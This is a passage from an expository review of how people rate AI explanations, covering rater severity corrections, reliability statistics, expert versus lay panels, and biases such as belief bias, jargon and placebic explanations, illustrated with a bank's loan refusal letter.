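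Another part of the defence is that the raters agreed on relative quality even though they disagreed on absolute scores. This can happen, as the table of letters shows, but the paired comparisons offered as evidence do not establish it. Raters preferred the new method's explanations to those from SHAP and from LIME, another standard method based on influential features, in 62% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the rival and the criterion. A majority like that can arise with little agreement between raters. If every choice independently had a 68% chance of going to the new method, two raters would make the same choice 0.68² + 0.32² = 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They might agree more often if their dissenting choices fell on the same scenarios, but the percentages are not enough to establish this. The comparisons also set one method against another, while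 the alphas concern whether raters could tell this method's better explanations from its worse ones. To show agreement in ranking, the study needed to correlate the raters' scores across scenarios.

A better defence, which the paper does not make, is that alpha is low whenever the rated material varies little in quality, even if raters' scores are close. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reports something like this in scores for the factual accuracy of news summaries. Two raters gave the same score out of seven 68.5% of the time, but a coefficient that allows for chance agreement was only 0.50, because so many of the scores were 7. If all the greenhouse explanations were about equally good, the raters' scores could be fairly similar despite an alpha of 0.12. A table of how often each rater gave each score would show whether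 they were.

Averaging over raters makes the score for a single explanation more reliable. The formula that gave Cronbach's alpha for *k* items, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), also gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters, where *r* is now the reliability of one rater. With the reported alphas as *r*, the average over all seven raters has a reliability of 0.71 for clarity, 0.53 for trust and 0.49 for accuracy. Reaching 0.80 for accuracy would take about 30 such raters. This calculation assumes that raters are judging the same quality and differ only by random error. If theorists and practitioners want different things, as Naagarajan and colleagues argue, the means are harder to interpret, and more raters would only give a more precise average of two opinions.

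The overall mean of 3.43 is less certain than 155 ratings would suggest, because they come from only seven people. If the raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 2.8 to 4.1, which includes the midpoint of the scale, however many scenarios each person judged. The order of the four means is somewhat more certain, since the same people rated all four qualities and a severe rater probably lowered all of them.

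### Taking severity out of the scores

The simplest correction is to centre each rater, which means subtracting the rater's own mean from each score and adding back the mean of the whole table:

corrected score = score − rater's mean + overall mean

Ana loses a point everywhere, Ben gains one and Carla stays the same:

| Rater | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
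| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Centring raises alpha from 0.08 to 0.69. The remaining disagreement comes from Carla's different view of Letters 3 and 4. The new figure slightly overstates agreement, because centring forces the raters' averages to match, and it no longer indicates whether they would agree on which letters meet a cut-off of 4.

The letters' means have not changed. When every rater scores every letter, a strict rater lowers each letter's mean equally, which doesn't affect the comparison. Severity distorts comparisons when some scores are missing. If we leave out Carla, and Ana never scored Letter 1 and Ben never scored Letter 3, then Letter 1 has only Ben's 3 and Letter 3 has only Ana's 4. Letter 3 appears better than Letter 1, though it is worse. Centring restores the right order but makes the gap 0.67 instead of 1, because it assumes that both raters saw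 letters of the same average quality, when only Ben saw the best one.

A mixed-effects model avoids that assumption by estimating the letters and the raters together:

score = μ + qᵢ − sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, qᵢ is how far letter *i* is above or below average, sⱼ is the severity of rater *j*, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. Ana and Ben both scored Letters 2 and 4, and Ana scored each two points higher. Adjusting for this difference in severity recovers the full gap of 1. The model usually treats letters and raters as random draws from larger populations and pulls estimates based on few scores towards the average.

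Hughes shows that Krippendorff's alpha, in the version used above, corresponds to a model of this kind without the term for raters, so it counts all differences in severity as error. Including the term splits the variance in the full table of twelve scores into 0.44 between letters, 0.94 between raters and 0.22 left over. The variance between raters is about twice that between letters. Without the severity component, the share due to the letters is 0.44/(0.44 + 0.22) = 0.67, close to the figure after centring. These estimates are rough because there are only three raters. The model also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, that Ben is equally strict with every letter, and that all raters are equally erratic.

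Equal steps are a doubtful assumption near the ends of a scale. Ana cannot give an excellent letter more than 5, so the gap between her and Ben has to shrink there. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by modelling the choice between neighbouring scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this form, with λ here standing for severity:

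log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives the score *k*. The other terms are the quality of the explanation (θ), how hard the questionnaire item is to score well on (δ), the severity of the rater (λ) and the threshold for moving from the score below up to *k* (τₖ). If θ is 1 and both δ and τ₄ are 0, a lenient rater with λ = −1 has log-odds of 2 for giving a 4 rather than a 3, which makes a 4 about 7.4 times as likely. A strict rater with λ = 1 has log-odds of 0, so the two scores are equally likely. Because each threshold is estimated separately, the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

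In exchange, the model requires each item, explanation and rater's severity to have the same effect whichever others it is combined with. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the items, and they favor investigating it over switching to a more flexible model. They also found that agreement can look good even when the response scale isn't working. Nine language models rating social media comments had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on an item about violence, although the thresholds between its five responses were out of order.

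A rater's severity can drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, and a rater may be hard on some explanations and easy on others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists constant severity and equal consistency across raters among the unrealistic assumptions of common many-facet Rasch models. Some raters also stay in the middle of the scale whatever they read, which is called centrality. Centring does not correct for this, but a Rasch model can account for it by giving each rater separate thresholds.

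Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted such a model to the news summaries, which 15 raters had scored for four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two language models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. They conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the ranking. They may be right, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they were given, so a harsh rater should have lowered the scores of all the sources together. They also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a further term. Separate fits can have different zero points, and they do not explain what makes the results comparable. The new ranking is therefore better evidence that the choice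 of correction matters than that the two models were best.

### When raters share no explanations

Suppose Ana scores only Letters 1 and 2, giving 5 and 4, while Ben scores only Letters 3 and 4, giving 2 and 1. Ana's average is three points higher. Her letters may be three points better, the letters may be equally good and Ben three points stricter, or the gap may be a mixture of the two. In the mixed-effects formula, the bank could add a point to the quality of both of Ben's letters and a point to his severity, and every predicted score would stay the same. The full table shows that Ana's letters are one point better and Ben is two points stricter, but no statistical method could determine this from these four scores alone.

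Software may still give an answer. Centring, for example, gives Letters 1 and 3 the same corrected score, because it assumes that the two batches are equally good on average. A mixed-effects or Rasch model needs a similar assumption to separate differences between the batches from differences between the raters. The assumption is reasonable if the bank assigned many letters to raters at random, but not if Ana got the new versions and Ben the old ones.

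Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings for each output, but they stress that the sets of outputs raters score must also overlap. If five people scored only the old letters and five others only the new ones, the groups would share no letters by which to compare their severity. The overlap can be a chain, where Ana shares some letters with Ben and Ben shares others with Carla, though estimates are unstable when the chain is long and few letters link the raters. The easiest arrangement is to have everyone score a few of the same letters. If the bank's rise from 3.1 to 3.8 came from two different groups of ten, each reading one version, no severity correction can show how much of it was due to the letter.

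### Disagreement worth keeping

All three corrections assume that a rater's consistently low scores reflect his severity, but sometimes they reflect flaws in the explanations. Suppose all four letters omit instructions for appealing, and only Ben notices. He marks every letter down by two points, and the correction removes his objection from the data. The bank should ask a severe rater for his reasons before adjusting his scores.

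Differences in what raters need are even easier to miss. Say that a data scientist gives the SHAP list 5 for usefulness and the written paragraph 2, and an applicant gives the list 2 and the paragraph 5. Both raters and both explanations average 3.5, so neither rater is severe and neither explanation appears better. A mixed-effects model with only the terms above would put the whole disagreement into the leftover error, even though it comes from the raters' different needs. The bank can instead estimate each explanation's quality separately for each group, or report the groups' ratings separately.

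Accounting for differences between groups of raters is harder when nobody knows the groups in advance. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups raters by their patterns of answers and places each text on a scale of racism as each group understands it, without forcing a consensus. This approach could be applied to explanations, but it needs many ratings from each person, and clustering alone doesn't show why the raters in a group agree.

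Some disagreement arises because the question is vague. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrik's Cube* that untrained evaluators often have to choose their own criteria. They left clarity out of their scheme for judging explanations because it was too vague, and used yes-or-no judgments on narrower points such as grammar, word choice and conciseness, with definitions and examples. Their raters also start by establishing the task, the audience and the goal. If disagreement shrinks after the bank does the same, much of it was probably about what "clarity" meant. If the same people give the same conflicting answers a few weeks later, and the split follows their jobs or their knowledge, the disagreement probably reflects different needs.

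*VetScore* (2026) applies a severity model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of how harmful claims in veterinary answers could be, both to look for the causes of low agreement and to combine the scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) observes that under such a model, raters of different severity should give the same text different scores, and what matters is that each rater is consistent. It also warns that raters can agree on a biased judgment. The bank's panel might share a bias about the three credit cards, and correcting for severity would not reveal it.

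## How experts and lay people rate the same explanation

Two groups of raters, such as data scientists and loan applicants, can each agree among themselves but disagree with each other. A study can detect this only if both groups rate the same explanations on the same questions, and few studies are set up that way. Some papers pair an expert study with a lay study, as *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) did with the System Causability Scale, and others ask each group different questions.

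### Template answers and a language model's answers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, October 2025) makes the most direct comparison of expert and lay ratings. It uses 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people questioned a chat system about its predictions of loan approval or diabetes risk. That system built its answers from templates written in advance. Feustel and colleagues had a language model write a second answer to each question, using only the material in its prompt. (The paper calls this model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.) Five exchanges covered each of four kinds of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, similar past cases, and passages of domain knowledge, such as an argument about glucose testing.

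Nine AI experts and eleven lay people rated both answers from 1 to 5 on four statements. They could see the prediction and explanation that each answer was supposed to convey, and were instructed to count anything outside that material as incorrect, however plausible. In principle, a lay rater could therefore check factual correctness by comparing the answer with that material.

| Quality | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay: template | Lay: language model |
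|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups clearly preferred the language model's answers on the first three qualities. On correctness, experts rated them 0.72 below the templates. Lay raters put them 0.20 above, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). According to the paper's abstract, however, lay raters found the language model more accurate.

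Feustel and colleagues predicted that experts would rate the language model lower for correctness than lay people would, and they consider this tentatively supported. But the two groups' overall averages for the language model were almost the same, 3.82 and 3.79. The larger difference was for the templates, which experts rated almost a full point higher than lay people did. Some templates were technical and awkwardly written, and lay raters may have hesitated to call an answer accurate when they couldn't follow it. They gave their lowest marks for correctness, 3.17, to the templates for counterfactuals and similar cases, both of which involve numbers. If lay raters marked the templates down because they couldn't follow them, their main difficulty was recognising accurate answers, and plainer templates might have helped them more than a warning about fluent language models.

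The overall figures also combine kinds of explanation on which the groups agreed with kinds on which they didn't. This is how far the language model's answers scored above or below the templates for correctness:

| Kind of explanation | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | −2.20 | −0.63 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.81 | +0.60 |
| Similar cases | −0.40 | +0.63 |
| Domain knowledge | +0.08 | +0.20 |

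For SHAP values, experts gave the templates 4.55 and the language model 2.35. The chat system drew its bar charts so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes went back to the usual reading and got a feature's effect backwards. Lay raters also gave the language model lower marks, but the difference was smaller and not significant. Feustel and colleagues suspect that lay raters marked it down because its answers lacked the templates' references to the accompanying graph. If so, they may not have noticed any errors. They still preferred the language model's SHAP answers overall.

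### Weak points in the ratings

Some SHAP graphs failed to display, and a faulty form let people skip questions. Only three experts and four lay people fully rated all 20 dialogues, so Feustel and colleagues brought in extra raters for particular kinds of explanation. Judging from the rating counts, about eight experts scored each counterfactual answer but only about four scored each SHAP answer, so the 2.35 average comes from 20 ratings by a handful of people. The significance tests also treat every rating as independent, although each person gave many.

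The lay raters came from the research team's personal networks. They were German speakers who felt confident in English, but nobody tested how well they read it. Because they knew the researchers, they may have guessed which answer the project was about. The language model's answers were also better written than the templates, so the study can't separate the effect of an answer's source from that of its writing quality. An accurate template in good English might have been rated highest on every quality.

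Raters within each group agreed moderately on coherence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 among experts and 0.49 among lay raters) and usefulness (0.56 and 0.42), and less on plausibility (0.34 and 0.38). They barely agreed on factual correctness (0.02 and 0.04), even though Feustel and colleagues calculated alpha from the three raters in each group who agreed most. The low agreement may partly reflect how little the scores varied, since experts rated nearly all the templates close to 5. Experts' alpha for correctness was highest (0.30) for SHAP, where the template and language model answers differed most. Averaging 125 expert ratings can still reveal a real gap between templates and language model, but with agreement this low, the ratings are not a reliable way to tell which answers contained mistakes.

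### What happens when the groups are pooled

Suppose a developer ignores the difference between the groups and averages everyone's ratings for correctness. If *p* is the share of experts on the panel, the language model's lead over the templates is

lead = −0.72p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 − 0.92p

The lead is zero when *p* is 0.20/0.92, or about 22%. For a panel of ten:

| Experts on the panel | Language model's lead | Pooled verdict |
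|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | Language model more accurate |
| 1 | +0.11 | Language model more accurate |
| 2 | +0.02 | Practically a tie |
| 3 | −0.08 | Templates more accurate |
| 5 | −0.26 | Templates more accurate |

If a panel has one expert, replacing two of its lay raters with experts is enough to turn it against the language model, even though the answers and each person's opinions stay the same. Correcting for how harshly each rater scores doesn't change this, because each rater scores both versions.

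The 22% threshold is rough because the lay lead of 0.20 is so uncertain. If the true lead were 0.50, experts would need to be 41% of the panel to reverse it, and if it were zero, a single expert would be enough. The threshold also depends on the mix of explanations. SHAP made up a quarter of the lay ratings but only 16% of the expert ones. Giving all four kinds equal weight in both groups lowers the threshold to 19%, while leaving SHAP out raises it to 56%. A panel split evenly between experts and lay people would therefore rate the language model slightly more accurate without the SHAP answers and clearly less accurate with them.

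Pooling expert and lay ratings can also raise the average score from one round to the next. The templates alone would score 3.69 for correctness from a panel with one expert in ten and 3.88 from a panel with three in ten. If the bank recruited a larger share of data scientists for its second round, an unchanged letter could likewise gain about 0.2.

### Physicians and lay readers on medical answers

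Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers, which three chat models had written to 30 questions from a medical forum. These were answers to health questions, so they explained no AI system's output. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, and the two groups rated different qualities:

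| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Actionability (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Trustworthiness (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while lay raters found them about equally good. This is true of trustworthiness, where the lay averages differ by only 0.15. But on actionability (whether the advice gives clear steps to take), the lay averages differ by 0.71 and follow the same order as the physicians' scores. On ease of understanding, they follow the opposite order. The simplest reading is that fuller answers gave people more to act on but were harder to get through. Among ChatGPT's 30 answers, too, lay people tended to find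 the ones that physicians rated more complete harder to understand (r = −0.38). This is one of 45 correlations in the paper, eight of which were significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

Most of the correlations between physicians' and lay people's scores were weak, but the ratings were too noisy to produce strong correlations. Averaged over the whole panel, the ratings had a reliability of 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay group, so even if both groups had been judging the same quality, their averages would correlate at only about √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5. The paper also presents the physicians' ratings as judgments of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the finished answers, so they could judge the medical content but not how the model had reached those answers.

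Expert and lay ratings differ more for text summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the median rating from crowd workers with expert ratings and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance and −0.35 for consistency. The crowd workers barely distinguished between the criteria. Alpha can be negative just because some raters score more harshly than others, as it was for Ana and Ben, so these figures don't establish that the crowd put the summaries in the wrong order.

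### Training in AI brings a bias of its own

An older experiment gives a reason not to treat expert ratings as the right answers and lay ratings as approximations to them. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and 53 crowd workers with no AI background. The robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. They moved identically and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. A viewer can use them to see which move the software rates highest, but not why. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness,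 how much confidence they had in each, and whether each deserved a second chance after failing.

The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall in both groups. The students preferred it to the announcing robot on all five questions, but the crowd workers clearly preferred it only for friendliness. Several crowd workers valued the plain announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said. The groups differed mainly over the robot with the numbers. The students' odds of ranking it higher were about twice those of the crowd workers, and almost nine times as high for understandability.

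Even so, the students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, although they thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent. Many assumed that an algorithm they couldn't follow must be sound, or that they could use the numbers to debug the robot later, but only a small minority worked out what the numbers were. Some crowd workers were impressed because the output confused them, including one who considered the robot intelligent "because I could not understand" it.

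Students partway through a degree have less experience than professionals, and they differ from crowd workers in more than their AI training. Developers would also rarely show anyone unlabeled numbers. But if a data scientist rates the bank's SHAP list 5 for usefulness, part of that score may come from her general comfort with numbers. She could test this by using the list to predict the model's decision on a similar applicant.

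More education or expertise doesn't necessarily make people stricter judges of explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of 128 people, adding language-model explanations to XAI charts raised trust more than twice as much among participants educated beyond a bachelor's degree as among the rest. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts gave higher scores than lay people.

### Experts who disagree with one another

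The clearest evidence of how much experts in one field can differ comes from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Ten clinicians (nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar) estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each clinician judged 65 images at each of three stages: first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of the model's training images, to show that "this looks like that".

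The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations reduced it further to 14.3, a change small enough to be due to chance. The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, the worst by 4.6 days. The clinicians also disagreed about whether the explanations had helped, and few gave ratings near the middle of the scale. One wrote that the explanations had improved their "trust and understanding". Another found them very confusing because the highlighted areas often bore no relation to the image.

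None of the characteristics that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including the clinicians' age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those whose errors had shrunk (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). That correlation could easily change with a different sample, since it comes from only ten people, and there were exceptions. The clinician whose error grew most said it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion.

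These clinicians count as expert raters because they are trained in fetal ultrasound, but they normally determine age by measuring the head. Nicolson and colleagues point out that there are no experts at estimating age by eye. The same caution applies to software testing. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, recruited 27 software professionals to rate explanations of why two similar inputs make a program behave differently, such as why two dots in a row make an email address invalid. Only two called themselves experts in this kind of testing, and five were unfamiliar with it. The average ratings for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness were all between 3.7 and 3.8, with standard deviations of at least 1.1.

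One explanation, about calendar dates, contained a claim that the language model had made up. The professionals' median score for its correctness was 3, "neither agree nor disagree", so at least half of them did not mark it as incorrect. The explanation still scored well below the others, with a median of 2 for usefulness, so they did notice that something was wrong. But if the study had asked only one professional, it would have had a good chance of missing the error.

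### Choosing the panel

The main argument for expert panels is that experts can notice errors and omissions that lay people miss. An applicant who doesn't know which factors led to her refusal is unlikely to notice that a letter leaves out the most important one. Experts may also agree with each other more, so fewer are needed. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, agreement between two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the quality they rated, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 for lay raters. Under the formula for averaging over raters, about six people with a reliability of 0.27 are needed to match one with a reliability of 0.69. This advantage depends on the task, though. Feustel and colleagues' experts agreed no more about correctness than the lay raters did, and agreement is of little use if it comes from a shared bias in favor of numbers.

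Intended users should be asked to rate explanations because some qualities depend on them. An expert who rates how well an applicant will follow a letter is predicting someone else's understanding, and Ehsan and colleagues warn that developers tend to design explanations for people like themselves. Users don't always share experts' approval. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined 22 pieces of advice that experts had rated as perfect and could not show that participants found them easier to act on than other answers, though with so few answers it could have missed a moderate difference. Users also sometimes have better information, as when an applicant knows that her file omits her second job.

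This argument works only if the raters resemble the users. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the XAI Gap* that non-experts found a language model's explanations clearer than LIME's charts. They recruited 56 people through a university mailing list and professional and social networks, 39 of whom were from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A physicist may know nothing about AI and still be more at ease with a bar chart than most people who apply for loans. Crowd workers are more varied, but a worker imagining a loan refusal has less reason to read the letter closely than someone who has just been refused.

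Many of these objections no longer apply if each group judges what it is best placed to judge. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, evaluated an app, made by Lamb's own company, that rewrites medical notes in plain language. Fifteen health professionals compared ten rewritten notes with the originals and judged accuracy, completeness and safety, while 54 people recruited as patients rated five rewritten notes and answered questions about their content. Both groups also rated clarity, with almost equal averages of 4.53 and 4.58. But the professionals flagged a rewritten note as unsafe or misleading in 12.7% of their assessments, which the patients' clarity ratings alone would not have shown.

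When experts and lay people answer entirely separate questions, their ratings can't be compared. Afolabi and colleagues can't say whether physicians would also have found ChatGPT's answers the hardest to understand, because they asked only the lay raters. The bank would learn more by asking both groups every question and deciding in advance which group's answers count on each one. Applicants' ratings could decide clarity and usefulness, while data scientists could use the SHAP list to decide correctness. A confirmed error would block the letter regardless of its other scores. If the bank averaged the ratings instead, a few extra points for warmth could outweigh the false sentence about the credit cards.

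The bank could also give each group its own version. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, describe a software package that uses a language model to write the text beside a SHAP chart for either a general or an expert reader. Separate versions may serve both groups better, but a difference between their scores could then come from the texts, the readers or both. To separate these effects, some data scientists would have to rate the applicants' version, and some applicants would have to rate the data scientists' version.

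Even with separate scores, the bank has to decide what to do when the groups want incompatible things. Suppose the data scientists insist on a sentence about existing debts, but applicants find the letter harder to follow with it. The bank can first try a simpler wording and show the new letter to both groups. If the conflict remains, it has to decide whether the sentence is worth making the letter less clear to applicants.

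## What sways a rater besides the quality of the explanation

A reader's score for the bank's refusal letter can depend on what she already believed about credit cards, or on which letter she read just before. These influences favour some explanations over others, whereas a severe rater marks every letter down, so they can change which version the bank keeps. Researchers have tested them mostly on lay people, but experts may be just as susceptible. In one experiment on first impressions, the people who knew the subject were the ones who lost trust.

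### Prior beliefs and a rater's own reasons

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, showed that prior beliefs can affect which explanation method looks best. They gave 123 crowd workers questions about Wikipedia passages and asked them to predict which words a language model would pick as its answer. Some workers also saw highlights on the ten words that one of two methods ranked as most important to the model. The first method, plain gradients, measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each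 word. The second, integrated gradients, adds up these measurements along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

The model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so a worker who ignored the highlights and always gave the right answer would have matched it three times out of four. To take away that advantage, González and colleagues trained a second model to follow an absurd rule: find the last word of the question and answer with its first appearance in the passage. That model was right only about 15% of the time. The workers predicted the two models' answers this often:

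| Model | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Absurd model | 16% | 58% | 69% |

Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the sensible model but worse with the absurd one. Without highlights, workers facing the absurd model gave the correct answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer, even though after every question they saw its answer.

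In a second experiment, 48 workers compared the highlights for two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one was the absurd model, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. In other comparisons, the alternative was a weaker version of the sensible model, so workers could no longer succeed by rejecting highlights that looked ridiculous. Their accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing, but was still 85% with plain gradients.

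These experiments measured predictions and choices, not ratings. Besides making prior beliefs useless, changing the model may have produced a rule that plain gradients describe better. But prior beliefs affect ratings too, and newer systems haven't removed the problem. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied trust in answers from systems that look up documents before responding. Participants' background knowledge strongly shaped their trust, and some dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt sure of the topic.

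González and colleagues do not establish how experts would have performed. They suggest that engineers might benefit more from integrated gradients, but experts also bring more prior beliefs to the task. A loan officer who has always thought that long loans are risky may readily accept a letter that gives the loan's length as the reason.

Raters may also prefer explanations that match the reasons they would have given themselves, and some studies ask about this match directly. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 annotators rate explanations of image classifications, and their first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the result. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map highlights the water, and anyone who would have pointed to the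 hull should give it a low score on that question. The score doesn't show whether people also trust an explanation less when it differs from their own. Researchers could test this by comparing equally faithful explanations and checking whether raters place more trust in those closer to their own.

Some evidence suggests that people's own opinions can outweigh a plausible explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants got an AI's prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and others got no explanation. Participants tended to favour their own intuitive choices.

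The main control for belief bias is to include cases where the system behaves unexpectedly. The bank could include several refusals where credit cards lowered the estimated risk, and check whether accurate letters about them score worse than accurate letters with unsurprising reasons. González and colleagues also recommend using fictional subjects that nobody has beliefs about, and removing time limits, because people fall back on their beliefs when rushed.

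### Technical language

Unfamiliar terms like "debt-to-income ratio" confused some of the bank's raters, but such terms can also raise scores, depending on the rest of the explanation and the questions in the questionnaire.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 lay people. In the first, participants read circular explanations, which just restate the thing they are supposed to explain. One explained why scented candles cause bladder cancer by stating that they change how bladder cells replicate. A second version added a mention of "base excision repair", and a third used that term in place of plain words, so that its length matched the original's. Two further experiments did the same with partial and complete explanations. On seven-point scales, the jargon changed the ratings as follows:

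| Kind of explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: same length | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

(Changes of 0.10 or less could easily be due to chance.) Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an authoritative term fills it. Participants did think that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, even for complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying.

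Cruz and Lombrozo tested two ways to reduce the effect of jargon, both of which exposed the information missing from circular explanations. In one experiment, participants rated the explanations, tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, and then rated the explanations again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. In another, answering a follow-up question that required the missing information reduced the advantage from about 0.95 to 0.55.

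The experiments used scientific explanations, so applying their results to loan letters takes some guesswork. A vague letter that cites "an adverse debt-to-income ratio" might satisfy readers more than an equally vague letter in plain words, but the same phrase would probably lower the scores of a full explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo did not test experts, but they think a better-informed audience might question whether the jargon is relevant. Expertise may not be enough to make readers question it, though, since the AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' experiment were impressed by numbers that few of them could interpret.

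### Explanations with no information in them

A circular explanation can affect people even without jargon. In a 1978 psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go first at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was having to make copies, which added no information. Such explanations are called placebic, after placebo pills.

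Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, for example that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The other ten got real ones, which described how the app calculated her needs and how certain the calculation was.

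Eiband and colleagues compared three groups of ten people using an app that recommended lunch. One group got no explanations, one got real explanations, and one got placebic explanations, which give no real information. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad the app recommended, but nobody without explanations did. Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic and real explanations may produce similar trust, although six people with real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. With groups this small, even the difference between four people choosing salad and none could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

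*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment with more mixed results. In it, 189 people without relevant expertise practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. A useful explanation might point out that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The placebic version stated that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run, which the answer on the screen already showed. On a later test, people who had read the useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for people who had read none.

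The useful and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But two of the three satisfaction items were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. On items about whether the explanations had helped, the useful ones scored slightly higher, but the data were too uncertain to show whether the two kinds differed. People given placebic explanations were also not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people given none. The experiment therefore shows that enjoyment is a poor measure of an explanation's content. It shows less clearly that people can't recognise an empty explanation when asked about the explanation itself.

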